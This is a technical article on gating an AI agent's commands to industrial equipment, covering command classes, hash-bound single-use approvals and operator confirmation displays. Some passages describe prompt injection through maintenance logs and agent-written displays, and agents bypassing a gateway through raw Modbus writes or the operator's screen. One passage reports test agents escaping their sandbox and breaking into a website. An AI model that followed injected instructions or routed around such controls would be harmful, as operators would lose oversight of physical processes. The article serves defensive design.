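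Even an agent's shutdown commands should need confirmation, because an unneeded shutdown has its own hazards. Cutting off the steam could ruin a batch in a reactor that needs heat, and restarting a plant is often riskier than running it. The agent may also be responding to a drifting sensor or a prompt injection. Holding its proposal does little harm as long as the safety instrumented system (SIS) and the operator can act without it, and the agent can still alert the operator at once, because a message is not a control command. If the delay could cause an accident, the plant is relying on a language model for protection and needs a proper safety function.

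The exemption doesn't cover commands that an agent sends *to* a safety system. Raising the 10-bar limit or bypassing a sensor would weaken the protection the rule is meant to preserve. Morrison's scheme has no class for commands that an agent should never be allowed to send, but a plant needs one. CISA's advice on language models and safety decisions is a good reason to include every change to the safety system in that class.

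### Six commands at a waterworks

Suppose a waterworks treats 200 cubic metres of water an hour and pumps it straight into the mains. A controller doses chlorine at 2.0 milligrams per litre to kill germs. Engineers have judged any dose from 1.8 to 2.2 acceptable, and the gateway blocks values outside this operating band unless a person has approved them. The plant might class six of the agent's possible commands as follows.

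| Command | Class | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Read yesterday's chlorine trend | Observe | Nothing in the process changes |
| Raise the dose from 2.0 to 2.1 mg/L | Adjust | Every value in the band is acceptable, and the gateway enforces the band |
| Raise the dose to 3.0 mg/L | State-change | The value leaves the band, and nobody can recall water that has reached customers |
| Start a standby pump | State-change | The start can cause a pressure surge or damage a pump whose inlet valve is shut |
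| Switch the dosing controller from automatic to manual | State-change | The controller stops correcting the dose, with an effect that may appear hours later |
| Disable the high-chlorine alarm | State-change, or withheld from the agent | Operators lose the warning they would need to catch other mistakes |

The band of doses that don't need confirmation has to have fixed limits. If it allowed, say, 10% either side of the current dose, a series of small changes could bring the dose to any level without anyone confirming it.

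Commands outside the band should be allowed with approval, because they are sometimes right. After heavy rain, the incoming water may carry more organic matter, which uses up chlorine, so 2.2 mg/L may be too little. An operator who knows about the rain can approve 3.0 mg/L. The lower limit matters just as much, because a dose of 1.0 mg/L would save chemicals but might let germs through.

Starting the standby pump is the hardest command to classify. An operator can stop the pump again within seconds, which favours the adjust class, and fixed automation in many plants already starts standby pumps without confirmation. But a surge can burst a pipe before anyone reacts. Morrison and Whiteside also include starting or stopping a process among the actions that need a traceable human authorisation, although starting one extra pump may not count as starting a process. A plant could reasonably move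 the command to the adjust class if interlocks check the inlet valve and the tank level and a soft starter brings the pump up to speed slowly. Automatic starts after a pump failure don't come from the agent, so they don't pass through the gate.

Switching the controller from automatic to manual mode can raise the chlorine dose even if the agent changes no setpoint. At a flow of 200 cubic metres an hour, a dose of 2.0 mg/L requires 400 grams of chlorine an hour. In automatic mode the controller reduces this amount when the flow falls, but in manual mode it keeps feeding 400 grams an hour. When demand drops to 100 cubic metres an hour at night, the dose therefore doubles to 4.0 mg/L. A check on dose values alone would allow the change of mode.

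A team should rate a command to disable an alarm by the worst event the alarm is meant to reveal, even though the command has no direct effect on the water. With the alarm off, operators may take hours instead of minutes to notice a bad dose, by which time it is too late to reverse commands they could otherwise have undone. If the hazard analysis counts the alarm as a safeguard, the plant should not let the agent disable it at all.

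### The case for leaving some commands ungated

Approval takes time, and the adjust class exists because some commands do not justify it. In an early example, Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind built a system in 2016 that recommended settings for data centre cooling equipment, and staff decided whether to apply them. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports that operators learned some better practices from the system but found that carrying out its recommendations took too much effort and supervision, and they asked for the savings without the manual work.

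In the later version, neural networks received readings from thousands of sensors every five minutes and predicted how different combinations of actions would affect energy use. Among the combinations that met its safety constraints, the system chose the one with the lowest predicted use and sent it to the data centre. That is 288 choices a day, which would take one person almost five hours to approve at a minute each.

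Google removed the approval step but kept other limits. The AI system discarded actions in which it had low confidence. It checked the remaining actions against constraints that the operators had set, and the local control system checked those actions again before carrying them out. Operators could switch from AI control back to conventional rules at any time. Gamble and Gao report that, by Google's own measurements, the improvement in cooling efficiency over the historical baseline rose from 12% at launch to around 30% nine months later.

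Direct control clearly saved the operators time, but those results don't show that it saved more energy than advice did. MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018) put the savings under the earlier advisory system at around 40%. The two figures may not measure the same thing. Gamble and Gao also say they confined the autonomous system to a narrower operating range, accepting that this could reduce the savings.

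Yokogawa, a Japanese maker of control systems, has taken AI control further into hazardous processes. In a test it announced with the chemical company JSR, an AI system ran a distillation column, which separates liquids by their boiling points, for 35 consecutive days in January and February 2022 (Yokogawa, 2022). Conventional control had failed when sudden weather changes disturbed the column, so experienced operators had been setting the valves by hand. The AI set the valve openings directly, which is a stronger form of control than changing a setpoint.

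The system used reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error which actions earn the highest score. It trained on a simulator built from the plant's design data. The companies then checked its behaviour against past records and live data, and asked veteran operators whether they were satisfied with its instructions. The plant's existing interlocks stayed in force, and staff had a plan for AI malfunctions. The project took 18 months. The companies report that people only had to monitor the column, "basically" nobody had to intervene, and the products met their specifications.

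The test resumed after a maintenance shutdown. Yokogawa (2023) reported that it had run for almost a year when the column's new owner, ENEOS Materials, formally adopted the system. The two companies say the system used 40% less steam than manual control, kept working despite outdoor temperatures that varied by about 40°C, and needed no new model after changes to the plant.

The next published case is larger. Yokogawa (2025) announced that several coordinated AI agents were controlling acid gas removal at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. The process uses a solvent called amine to strip unwanted gases from natural gas. These agents also use reinforcement learning, and the companies expanded the agents' control in three phases. In initial results, amine and steam use fell by 10 to 15%, power use fell by around 5%, and there were far fewer manual interventions. The published account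 is less complete than the previous one, since Yokogawa did not say how long the agents had been running and a detailed evaluation was still under way.

Direct AI control is becoming an ordinary product feature. Yokogawa's Japanese press release *「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売* (2026) announces a version of the company's main control system that supports AI control and includes AI functions as standard, with sales starting on 19 November 2026.

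All the performance figures come from companies that built, sold or used the systems, and companies seldom announce failed trials. None of the announcements includes how often an interlock blocked a command or an operator took over, which would be the most useful number for deciding whether to stop requiring approval. Still, a chemical company would be unlikely to permanently adopt a system that had caused serious trouble during the year-long test.

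The larger problem is that these systems differ from a language-model agent in ways that affect safety. The controller at the distillation column took in measurements and put out valve positions. It could not invent facts, follow injected prompts or write to a loop it wasn't connected to. It also did one job for thousands of hours, so a year of operation is good evidence of how it will do that job next year. A language-model agent might reduce a dose in the morning, start a pump at noon and change a mode in the evening, basing each command on different documents. A year without accidents would be much weaker evidence about its next command, which may be of a kind it has never issued before.

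The industrial cases give some support to the adjust class. Google and Yokogawa both kept limits outside the AI, and such limits work the same way whatever software chose the number. If the gateway holds the chlorine dose between 1.8 and 2.2 mg/L, a language model can pick a wasteful value in that range, but the water stays acceptable as long as the engineers chose the range correctly. These cases don't support letting the model start a pump without approval in response to an instruction in the log.

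## Where to enforce the gate and how to tie approval to one command

A confirmation gate needs an enforcement point, a component outside the agent that can refuse a command before it reaches the equipment. It is easier to instruct the agent to get an operator's approval for every state change, and the agent may well comply every time in tests. But the model may lose track of that instruction in a long task, or follow a malicious instruction planted in the maintenance log instead. Without an enforcement point, a pump will start if the agent then calls the tool without approval.

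### Keeping the refusal out of the agent's reach

An agent consists of a model and a harness, the software that connects the model to files, accounts and tools. Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* points out that ordering an agent to stop achieves little if it can still use its tools. The same is true of ordering it to ask for confirmation. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was putting through internal security tests escaped their supposedly offline test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. According to OpenAI, these were research systems with reduced safeguards, so we can't infer much from the incident about how often a plant's agent would exceed its limits, but it is a good reason not to depend on an agent's cooperation.

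One remedy is to keep the credentials away from the model. In a June message to an IETF mailing list, Songbo Bu (2026) argued for separating the component that uses an agent's credentials from the one that plans its actions. Even if a prompt injection misleads the planner, the component that uses the credentials can still enforce its own, narrower policy. On the steam header, the agent would have no password for the PLC or the SCADA server and could only submit requests to the gateway, which would hold the passwords.

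The agent must also be unable to edit the gateway's rules, permitted ranges or record of approvals. This is easy to get wrong when the agent and the gateway run on the same server, because an agent that can run system commands there may be able to rewrite the gateway's configuration file.

The most practical place for the gate is usually the gateway, or the SCADA or DCS server if the gateway writes through one. A check in the agent's harness is easy to add and can stop a bad call early, but any other program that can reach the gateway will bypass it. A check in the PLC would be the hardest to bypass, but many PLCs can't verify a signature.

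*A Setpoint Write Is Not Actuation* (Das, 2026), an Internet-Draft by independent inventor Sangam Das, puts the check in the last software component that can still refuse a command before an output changes. Commands must not be able to skip that component. If a command begins as a model's tool call, Das wants it checked once when the harness calls the tool and again just before the output changes, and it must pass both checks.

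### From a held write to a moving valve

In Das's main example, the authorised setpoint for pressure controller PIC-12 is 8.0 bar. After approval, but before the command reaches the controller, a faulty or compromised program changes the value to 18.0 bar. The message is correctly formed and comes from a client with valid credentials, so an ordinary control server would pass it on. Das's procedure is meant to block it.

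1. The enforcement software receives the write and holds it, so nothing has reached the controller yet.
2. It puts the device, tag, value, units and mode into one fixed form. A tag is the name of a data point, here the setpoint. The mode records, for example, whether the controller is accepting remote commands or is under local control.
3. It computes a hash of the result, which Das calls the write digest. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns text of any length into a 256-bit number, and changing a single character produces an unrelated number.
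4. It checks that the value is in the allowed range, the mode is suitable, the interlocks are clear, a permit to work covers the job, and the plant's rules have not changed since the request.
5. If a check fails, it refuses the write. Otherwise it stores evidence of the checks and issues an authority, a protected record that names this exact write and the component that may carry it out.
6. The write travels over the plant's ordinary protocol, together with a reference to the authority.
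7. The last component that can refuse computes a new hash from the write that has actually arrived and compares it with the hash in the authority. It also checks that the authority names this component, has not expired and has not been used.
8. If everything matches, the component marks the authority as used and carries out the write in a single operation. If anything differs, the output stays as it was.

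The 18.0 bar write has a different hash from the 8.0 bar write, so the comparison fails and the pressure doesn't change. The comparison also fails if an authority for PIC-12 is used on PIC-13, or if a remote write arrives after a technician has switched the controller to local.

Single-use authority matters most for commands that move something by a fixed amount, such as a "jog" command, which moves a robot joint one small step. If an attacker recorded an approved jog and sent it ten more times, each copy would have the correct hash, but the gate would reject it because the authority would already be marked as used.

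In Das's sample data, the authority expires after five seconds, which limits how long an approved write can wait in a queue. The authority doesn't exist until all the checks are complete, so the expiry doesn't limit the operator's time to decide. While the write waits, a maintenance crew might lock out the equipment or a permit might run out, so Das requires the last component to check the mode and interlocks again.

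The fixed form needs to be defined carefully because "8", "8.0" and "8.00" are the same pressure but different text, and would produce three different hashes. Das gives the example of 1.5 bar and 150 kPa, which are also the same pressure, and leaves the plant to decide before hashing whether to treat them as the same write.

The permit check could have helped with the temporary heat exchanger on the steam header. If the permit were in an electronic system linked to the gate and included the 8.2-bar rating, the gate could refuse 8.4 bar by itself. It can't read a paper permit in the control room. Das also rules out treating a permit as authority for any particular write, because a permit approves a whole class of work.

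Human approval is the weakest part of Das's text. He lets an agent propose a write but advises against making an agent the only checker of a physical change outside a pre-approved band. He says the enforcement software must refuse a write if a required approval is missing, but his pseudocode doesn't check for approval, and his sample records have no field for an approver's name or signature. A supplier who followed the pseudocode literally would build a gate that ties each write to a policy decision without verifying that a person had approved it.

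### What a matching hash leaves unproven

A matching hash proves that the write is the one the enforcement software checked, but not that the write is a good idea. If an agent proposes 18.0 bar, which is within the allowed range, and an operator approves it without looking, every comparison will succeed.

Errors can also enter after the comparison. If the gateway converts the value for the PLC only after finding a match, a wrong scaling factor can still turn an approved 8.4 bar into 84 bar. A gateway could reduce this risk by building the final message before the comparison, decoding it back into bar with a separately maintained table, and hashing the result.

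Morrison and Whiteside recommend a further check where a corrupted value would itself be a hazard, especially in functions with strict safety-reliability targets. The plant should confirm the result over a channel independent of the command path, such as a separate reading of the process, and let its safety logic handle any discrepancy. Because this check happens after the write, it can limit the harm but not prevent the command.

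### The five bindings of the Command Authority Envelope

Morrison and Whiteside's draft covers much of what Das leaves out about people. In the draft, signed evidence called the Command Authority Envelope accompanies each command. The envelope has up to five parts, called bindings.

- The *agent identity* lets the enforcement point verify the agent's signature on the request. It establishes which program sent the command and nothing more.
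- The *principal reference* names the person or organisation on whose authority the agent acts.
- The *authorisation grant* is the permission for a type of action on named equipment. The principal signs it, and it covers only the agent it names.
- The *binding moment* is a named person's signed approval of this exact command, given before the command takes effect.
- The *audit record* is an entry in a log that allows additions but no undetected changes. It must contain enough to trace the command back to the agent, the principal, the grant and any approval.

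The enforcement point must refuse a command if any binding required for that class of command is missing, malformed, expired, revoked or unverifiable. For example, if the gateway can't establish whether someone has revoked a permission, it must treat the command as unauthorised.

The envelope works as a confirmation gate because it binds the operator's approval to one command. The operator signs a hash of that command, so the approval cannot be used for another. The approval also expires and works only once. The enforcement point may accept only evidence it can verify, so the agent's claim that the operator agreed does not count as approval. The enforcement point must also have the trusted key in advance, because a valid signature from an unknown key proves only that somebody signed.

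This is stricter than the July version, in which Morrison required a lasting record that identified the person who decided but did not require that person's signature. Software could have written the record on the operator's behalf, so a compromised approval server could have recorded a false approval.

The August revision relies on another individual Internet-Draft for the signature. *Authorization Receipts for High-Risk Agent Actions* (Schrock, 2026) describes a receipt signed with the approver's key. The signed content includes the action's hash, the policy that applied, the intended recipient and a validity period. The signature can't prove the asserted link between an enrolled approver and a real person. If three operators share the login that unlocks a key, a valid receipt won't show which of them approved the command. The receipt also doesn't prove that the approver saw an accurate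 description of the command, which is a problem for the design of the display.

Enforcing single use also requires the gateway to keep a list of used approvals. If the list exists only in temporary memory, a restart erases it, and a used approval works again until it expires. Morrison and Whiteside therefore require the list to survive a restart. They also require each piece of equipment to have a single enforcement point, because two gateways with separate lists could each accept the same approval once. A standby gateway would need the up-to-date list before taking over.

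Das treats using up the authority and carrying out the write as one operation, but a gateway can't guarantee this across a network. If the reply to a Modbus write is lost, the gateway can't determine whether the PLC stored the value. Morrison and Whiteside call this outcome unresolved, and forbid the enforcement point to report it as either performed or refused. They consider a false report of refusal worse, because the operator would then believe that nothing reached the process. The enforcement point may not ask the agent to determine whether the write happened, and the approval counts as used, so a retry needs a new one.

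### How far the proposals have got

Neither draft is an established standard. Das's draft is a first version from late August 2026, submitted as an individual, and the IETF has not endorsed it. No later version, implementation or independent review appears to have been published by early October. Das also mentions what appears to be an international patent application covering related ideas, and a supplier would want to examine that application before building the scheme. In September he revised a companion draft, *Computation Is Not Authority* (Das, 2026), which proposes hardware enforcement for AI agents more generally, including industrial ones.

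The August revision of the Command Authority Envelope doesn't define how to pack the five bindings into one message, so two suppliers could follow it and still build incompatible products. Some of the components have running code. The project behind the receipts reports that one team's versions in three programming languages agree on 193 test cases, and that an outside developer's version passes some of them.

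The most useful published criticism of the envelope comes from Iman Schrock, who wrote the receipts draft. He pointed out that the earlier text had no term for an unresolved outcome and didn't require the record of used approvals to survive a restart. But the envelope depends on his work, so his review is not independent.

Two related drafts cover some of the missing engineering. *An Enforcement-Point Profile for Authorization Receipts* (Schrock, 2026) defines three possible responses from an enforcement point: allow, allow with signoff, and deny. A draft by Sharif describes a gateway that intercepts industrial traffic and handles signing and verification for older devices that can't do it themselves. Morrison and Whiteside refer readers to Sharif's draft for a worked message format, but they reject its trust check on safety commands.

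A plant can use the main ideas without waiting for a standard. A gateway would stop the 18.0 bar command if it stored the approved write, compared every field with what it was about to send, and accepted each approval only once.

### Two-step commands in DNP3 and IEC 61850

Some industrial protocols already require two messages before an output moves, which looks like a form of confirmation. DNP3, which is common in electricity and water utilities, has a sequence called select-before-operate. According to Software Toolbox, a supplier of industrial communication software, the control centre first sends a select message with all the details of the command, and the field device returns an identical copy. If the copy matches the original, the control centre repeats the request as an operate message. The device acts only if the operate message matches the select message.

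The select message arms the output without activating it (Rockwell Automation, *DNP3 Application Layer function codes*). It also starts a timer, which engineers set in seconds on Rockwell's controllers (Rockwell Automation, *Application Layer settings*). If the operate message arrives after the timer expires, the device rejects it and returns a timeout code, one of the status codes listed in Inductive Automation's *system.dnp3*.

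IEC 61850, a standard for electrical substations, offers a similar sequence. Selecting a breaker reserves it for one client (one connected program) until a timer runs out or the command ends, according to WinCC OA's *IEC 61850 control model*. The client can include the intended value in the selection and can cancel before execution. It can also request that the device check interlocks or synchronism, according to WinCC OA's *Command objects*. A synchronism check tests whether the voltages on the two sides of an open breaker are aligned closely enough to connect them. Because the client can also select "no check", the gate should choose this setting rather than leave it to the agent.

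The standard also has a variant called "enhanced security", in which the device supervises the result and reports how the command ended. NettedAutomation's *What is “Control with Enhanced Security”?* (2015) explains that the name has nothing to do with cybersecurity. The GE relay described in the manual *IEC 61850 PROTOCOL* allows 30 seconds for the operation to finish and reports a failure if it doesn't. An ABB *Application manual* specifies select-before-operate with enhanced security for the normal control of circuit breakers.

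Neither protocol requires both steps for every command. Schneider Electric's *Control Models* lists direct control, which has no selection step, among the IEC 61850 options. For DNP3, engineers can configure breaker control on ABB's REM615 relay with or without selection.

These sequences catch damaged messages, late messages and, in IEC 61850, two clients trying to operate one breaker at once. They don't check whether the decision to operate was right, because the same program can send both messages. If an agent wrongly concludes that breaker 12 should open, it will select breaker 12, receive a correct copy and operate breaker 12. Inductive Automation's software offers select-and-operate as a single function, so a model would make one tool call, with no pause between the steps. When an operator does the two steps by hand, the pause may give them time to notice a mistake, but the protocol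 doesn't require a person to be involved.

The gate should obtain human approval first and then send the select and operate messages in quick succession. If approval came between the two messages, the timer could run out while the operator was still reading. AVEVA's *SELECT and OPERATE* (2021) explains that the company's SCADA software suspends polling of a DNP3 unit while a selection is pending, because the protocol requires the next request to be the operate message. An operator who took a minute to decide would be looking at readings at least a minute old. In IEC 61850, the reservation would keep other clients from operating the breaker during that minute. Das adds that the operate message must have current authority for the selected point and value.

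The table compares what each mechanism can stop.

| Error | Two-step command | Write digest and single-use authority | Human approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| A network fault alters one of the two messages | Stops it | Stops it only if the fault comes before the final comparison | No effect |
| A program changes 8.0 to 18.0 bar after approval and puts 18.0 in both messages | No effect | Stops it | Comes too early |
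| A program repeats an approved command | No effect | Stops it | No effect |
| The agent proposes a wrong value within the permitted range | No effect | No effect | May stop it |
| The gateway uses the wrong scaling factor | No effect | No effect if conversion follows the comparison | Unlikely to stop it |

### Modbus and the routes around the gate

Modbus has no selection step, and its basic write request has no place for proof of authority. Das therefore puts enforcement in the gateway. It verifies the authority and then produces an ordinary Modbus write, so the PLC needs no new software.

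This protects the PLC only if nothing else can send it that message. A basic PLC will accept a Modbus write from any computer that can connect to it, normally on network port 502. An agent that can run its own network code on such a computer could write 18.0 bar directly, and the write would not appear in the gate's log. Das calls this an open alternate path and requires the plant to close it or list it as a known exception. The most reliable way to close it is to wire the gateway between the PLC and the rest of the network, so every message must pass through the gateway. A firewall rule that admits only the gateway's address is cheaper, but it works only if nobody changes the rule or takes over that address.

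Newer protocols still have this problem. OPC UA, a widely used standard for exchanging industrial data, can sign a client's session, but the signature only identifies the client. If the agent's session has permission to write to PIC-12, the server will accept 18.0 bar just as it would 8.0.

The search for routes around the gate should go beyond network ports. An engineering workstation can often replace the PLC's whole program. A production management system may forward setpoints from an office application, and a vendor's remote connection may reach the same registers. Some agents can also operate a computer's screen and mouse, and if one can open the operator's display, its clicks will look like the operator's.

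Das would let the operator's display stay outside the scheme during a pilot, but says the display eventually needs the same checks or a place on the list of exceptions. A permanent exception is better for an emergency control, because operators must be able to act when the approval system is down. The plant can then focus on keeping agents from reaching that display.

### Latency, lost control and other costs

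Checking a write takes much less time than waiting for a person. Das estimates that hashing the fields, verifying the authority and marking that authority as used would typically take well under 1 to 5 milliseconds if the software runs on the existing command server. He gives no measurements, but his checklist includes measuring the added delay. Even 50 milliseconds would make no practical difference to a steam header that needs minutes to settle at a new pressure.

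The same delay could disrupt a fast control loop. If a PLC recalculates a motor's output every 10 milliseconds, a 5-millisecond check would take up half the cycle, and a slow network reply could make the PLC miss the cycle. Das therefore leaves the inner loops in the PLC and checks only writes from agents and supervisory systems.

If the gate refuses every command it can't verify, an attacker who can't forge an approval may still be able to stop valid commands by blocking the service that checks approvals. Morrison and Whiteside acknowledge this as a possible loss of control. Their main defence is to let the enforcement point verify signatures offline, using stored copies of the keys and the list of revoked permissions.

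The plant then has to choose how old those copies may become. With a 24-hour limit, the agent can keep working through a day-long network failure, but an operator dismissed just after the connection failed might still have a working approval key for most of that day. A one-hour limit shortens that gap, but the agent loses its authority after an hour offline. Morrison and Whiteside require the plant to declare its limits and refuse commands once the copies are too old. They don't claim to have solved the management of keys across hundreds of devices that may stay in service for decades. Revoking a permission also can't recall a command that has already reached the process.

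The effect of a refusal depends on what happens to the equipment in the meantime. If the gate refuses a new setpoint for PIC-101, the PLC keeps the old one, and the operator can change it from the display. The safety system still works because it doesn't depend on the gate. The risk is greater if the agent has been adjusting twenty loops an hour and the plant no longer has enough staff to adjust them by hand. Before relying on the agent that heavily, the plant should establish how long the process can run on its last approved setpoints and ensure that enough operators are on shift to take over within that time.

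## Designing confirmation in the operator's display

A signed approval can prove which command someone released, but not that the operator understood it correctly. The operator's understanding depends on what the screen shows. If it shows only "Agent requests setpoint change. Approve?", the operator can do little except trust the agent.

### How the screen affects decisions

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested four approval screens on 80 volunteers. The volunteers approved or denied actions proposed by an AI agent doing office work, such as sending email or sharing documents. Each volunteer made twelve decisions on one of the screens, and half the actions broke a restriction that the agent's user had stated.

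| What the screen contained | Forbidden actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The user's restriction and a log of earlier steps as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, arranged around the action's combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

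Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. The benefit of rearranging them is less certain. After statistical adjustment, the last screen reduced forbidden approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, but the 95% interval ran from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. The volunteers were not control-room operators, and a plant's agent should make bad proposals far less than half the time, so readers shouldn't expect the same percentages in a plant. The fuller screens also took about twice as long to use as the short description, which is another reason to keep the list of gated commands short.

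Hossain and colleagues focused mainly on actions that look harmless alone but complete something forbidden. In their example, an agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and later asks to send the file to an approved auditor, although the user had allowed only summary totals.

The same thing could happen at the waterworks. Suppose an operator approves switching the chlorine controller to manual in the afternoon, and at 22:00 the agent asks to cut the flow from 200 to 100 cubic metres an hour. The request looks routine, but it would double the chlorine dose because the controller is in manual. The mode change would be in the log, several hours back. A better screen would show beside the buttons that dosing is in manual and that the new flow will raise the dose to 4.0 mg/L.

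A single sentence may not be enough to explain a longer chain of events. When a violation depended on several linked steps, volunteers approved 7 of 30 forbidden actions with either of the two screens that showed the most information. Hossain and colleagues suggest displaying such chains step by step.

### What the operator needs to see

Suppose engineers have set the upper limit of the operating band for PIC-101 at 8.3 bar, so the agent's request for 8.4 bar needs approval. The confirmation panel might contain the following.

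| Line | Example | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment | PIC-101, steam header pressure, boiler house | Held command and the plant's equipment list |
| Change | Setpoint from 8.0 to 8.4 bar gauge; measured pressure 8.0, read 4 seconds ago | Held command and a fresh reading |
| Predicted effect | Header reaches 8.4 bar in about 3 minutes; safety system acts at 10 bar | Engineers' process model and hazard analysis |
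| Active alarms | Dryer 2, low temperature | Alarm system |
| Evidence | Pressure trend for the past hour; operator's note on the dryer | Links to the original records |
| Not checked | Paper permits | List of records the gate cannot read |
| Way back | Restore 8.0 bar; pressure falls in about 5 minutes; any damage remains | Engineers' notes |
| Time left | 4 minutes 10 seconds, then the gate cancels the command and the setpoint stays at 8.0 | Gate's timer |
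| Agent's claim | "Dryer 2 is slow because header pressure is low." | Agent, unverified |

The gate has to write the display's equipment and change lines from the held command itself. If the agent wrote them, a prompt injection could make it describe a request for 9.5 bar as one for 8.4. The display should also show the value the gate decodes from the final message to the PLC, so that the operator can see if a wrong scaling factor has turned 8.4 bar into 84 before approving the command.

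A command's name doesn't always show what the command will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, a 2026 paper on agents' access to files, analysed 290 reports and found that uninformative approval prompts were a factor in 31. For example, a prompt to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. Similarly, an operator who approves starting a sequence or downloading a recipe to a batch controller authorises all the writes that follow. The panel should list those writes or, if there are hundreds, the equipment they affect and the highest and lowest value for each.

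The "not checked" line matters for the temporary heat exchanger because its 8.2-bar rating is recorded only on a paper permit. An empty permits field would suggest that no permit applied, whereas "not checked" gives the operator a reason to look at the permit board. Hossain and colleagues also recommend displaying missing evidence as missing. When they removed part of the data from the automatic monitor they had built to detect forbidden actions, the share of multi-step violations it caught fell from 86.2% to 63.8%.

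The agent's explanation can be useful, since it may point the operator to a slow dryer. But *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (Feng, Kim and colleagues, 2025), which reviews 22 agent systems, warns that an agent's displayed reasoning may not match the process that produced its action, and that agents might subtly nudge people toward approval. The explanation should therefore appear below the facts, in plain text and labelled as the agent's claim. The agent should not be able to add colours, links or buttons to the panel.

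The panel's position also matters, because a pop-up in the middle of the screen might cover readings the operator needs. The main standard for process displays is ANSI/ISA-101.01 (2015), from the International Society of Automation, and the international standard IEC 63303 (2024) was developed from it. Both organise displays in levels, from an overview of the plant down to the details of one device. They deal with displays in general, so each plant has to decide where an agent's request fits. A sensible arrangement is to put a small marker on the overview and the full panel beside the loop's own controls, where the operator can also see the trend and the valve. The panel should also avoid the colours the plant uses for alarms.

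### The proposed assistant for ALICE-FIT

*Proposal of an AI-Based Support Assistant for the ALICE-FIT Detector Setup* (Mermer, Muszyński and colleagues, 2025) describes a design for an assistant that puts these ideas into an existing control panel at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. The Fast Interaction Trigger (FIT) detects particle collisions and triggers data recording in the larger ALICE experiment, which can't collect physics data without it. Operators supervise FIT around the clock through WinCC OA, a commercial SCADA system.

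The assistant would start as a read-only adviser on an isolated network. It would read measurements, alarm histories and approved documents, and its answers would include the identifier, version and date of each document it used. An operator could then check whether the advice came from a current procedure.

Later, the assistant could propose a small set of "Quick Commands", which would work as follows.

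1. Experts approve a procedure in advance and limit its parameters. An example is resetting a particular group of the detector's electronic boards under known safe conditions.
2. The control system's role settings determine who can see or trigger the command.
3. The assistant proposes the command, with a reason in ordinary language and a preview of the low-level operations.
4. The operator confirms it in the WinCC OA panel.
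5. The command service checks the state of the detector and its equipment, and blocks the command if, for example, the beam is in an unexpected condition or a conflicting alarm is active.

The closed list is the strongest part of the design, because the assistant can't invent a new command or exceed a parameter's limits. Checking the machine's state after confirmation is also sound, since the beam may change while the operator is reading. The preview needs more work, because Mermer and colleagues say the assistant presents it but don't specify which program generates it. If the language model writes the preview, the operator is approving one more unverified claim. The command service should generate it from the operations it would carry out.

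This is still a proposal, and the paper reports no trial. CERN's June 2026 article *Online use of AI within ALICE* describes neural networks that help monitor data quality and lists AI agents for operational support as a subject for future investigation, but it does not mention the FIT assistant. No results from the assistant appear to have been published by early October 2026.

*Agentic Artificial Intelligence for Multistage Physics Experiments* (Hellert, Bertwistle and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant at the Advanced Light Source, a particle accelerator in Berkeley, California, that needs an operator's approval for every write to the control system. Operators use it through a web chat page or a command line, outside their ordinary control displays. In one experiment, the assistant wrote a script to move magnet devices through 30 positions and back while measuring the beam. Checking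 such a script requires reading Python, which is reasonable to expect of an accelerator physicist but not of most waterworks operators.

AutoPILOT, an assistant under development at the Advanced Photon Source near Chicago, is closer to the ALICE design. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (Du, Yin and colleagues, 2026) explains that the assistant drafts commands inside B-PILOT, a graphical program, also in development, for preparing and queuing measurements. The agent and the program share one record of the instrument's state, and the user reviews each draft before it is queued or run. B-PILOT also works without the agent, so users still have the controls if the AI service fails.

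Another tool at the same facility, BAIT MCP, passes agents' commands to instruments and deliberately has no confirmation step. Du and colleagues want the software that the person uses to work with the agent to ask for approval, so that all requests appear in one place. They acknowledge that if this software does not ask, the agent will move hardware without review. A plant can put all its approval requests on one screen and still have the gateway refuse any write that lacks an approval.

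### In-band and out-of-band confirmation

An operator can also confirm a command out-of-band, on a phone or a dedicated handheld device. The main reason is that an attacker may control the operator's workstation.

| | Control display | Separate device |
|---|---|---|
| Process context | Trends, alarms and neighbouring equipment are close at hand | Limited to a small screen |
| Speed | Seconds, if the operator is at the desk | Slower, and dependent on a charged battery and a signal |
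| If an attacker controls the workstation | The attacker can change what the operator sees or press "approve" | The attacker also needs the device, or has to deceive the person holding it |

In December 2015, attackers took over operators' workstations at Ukrainian electricity distributors and opened breakers through the operators' own controls. An attacker with the same access could approve an agent's commands, or make the screen show 8.4 bar while the gate held a command for 9.5 bar.

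The separate device helps only if it receives the held command directly from the gate and displays the equipment and value itself, as a banking app displays the payee and amount of a transfer. A six-digit code that the operator copies from the phone to the workstation offers much less protection, because it proves that the operator is present but the attacker can apply it to a different command.

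Even a well-designed confirmation device may not stop an attacker who controls the workstation. The operator's display can usually write to PIC-101 directly, so the attacker may not need the agent. Out-of-band confirmation is most useful for commands that the workstation cannot send on its own.

Requiring both kinds of confirmation for a command makes sense if a false approval could cause harm that nobody could correct in time, and if the process can wait for the extra step. A dose of 3.0 mg/L at a waterworks that pumps straight into the mains would justify both, provided the plant also stops the workstation from setting that dose alone. So would a change to the operating band, because every later command within that band would go through without confirmation. Raising the steam header to 8.4 bar would usually need confirmation only in the display. When a command needs both, the operator should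 first study it in the display, which shows the context, and then check the equipment and value on the device.

### Two-person approval

Some commands may need a second person as well as a second device. IEC 62443 requires a dual-approval function only at its highest security level, so most plants can decide when to use one. The usual arrangement, called maker-checker, separates the party that proposes an action from the one that checks it. An agent can be the maker, but Das advises against making it the only checker.

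A check is most valuable when the checker knows something the proposer doesn't. An operator may have seen the permit for the heat exchanger or heard a pump making an unusual noise. A second agent would probably read only the same records as the first. It can still be useful if it is allowed to refuse a command but not to release one.

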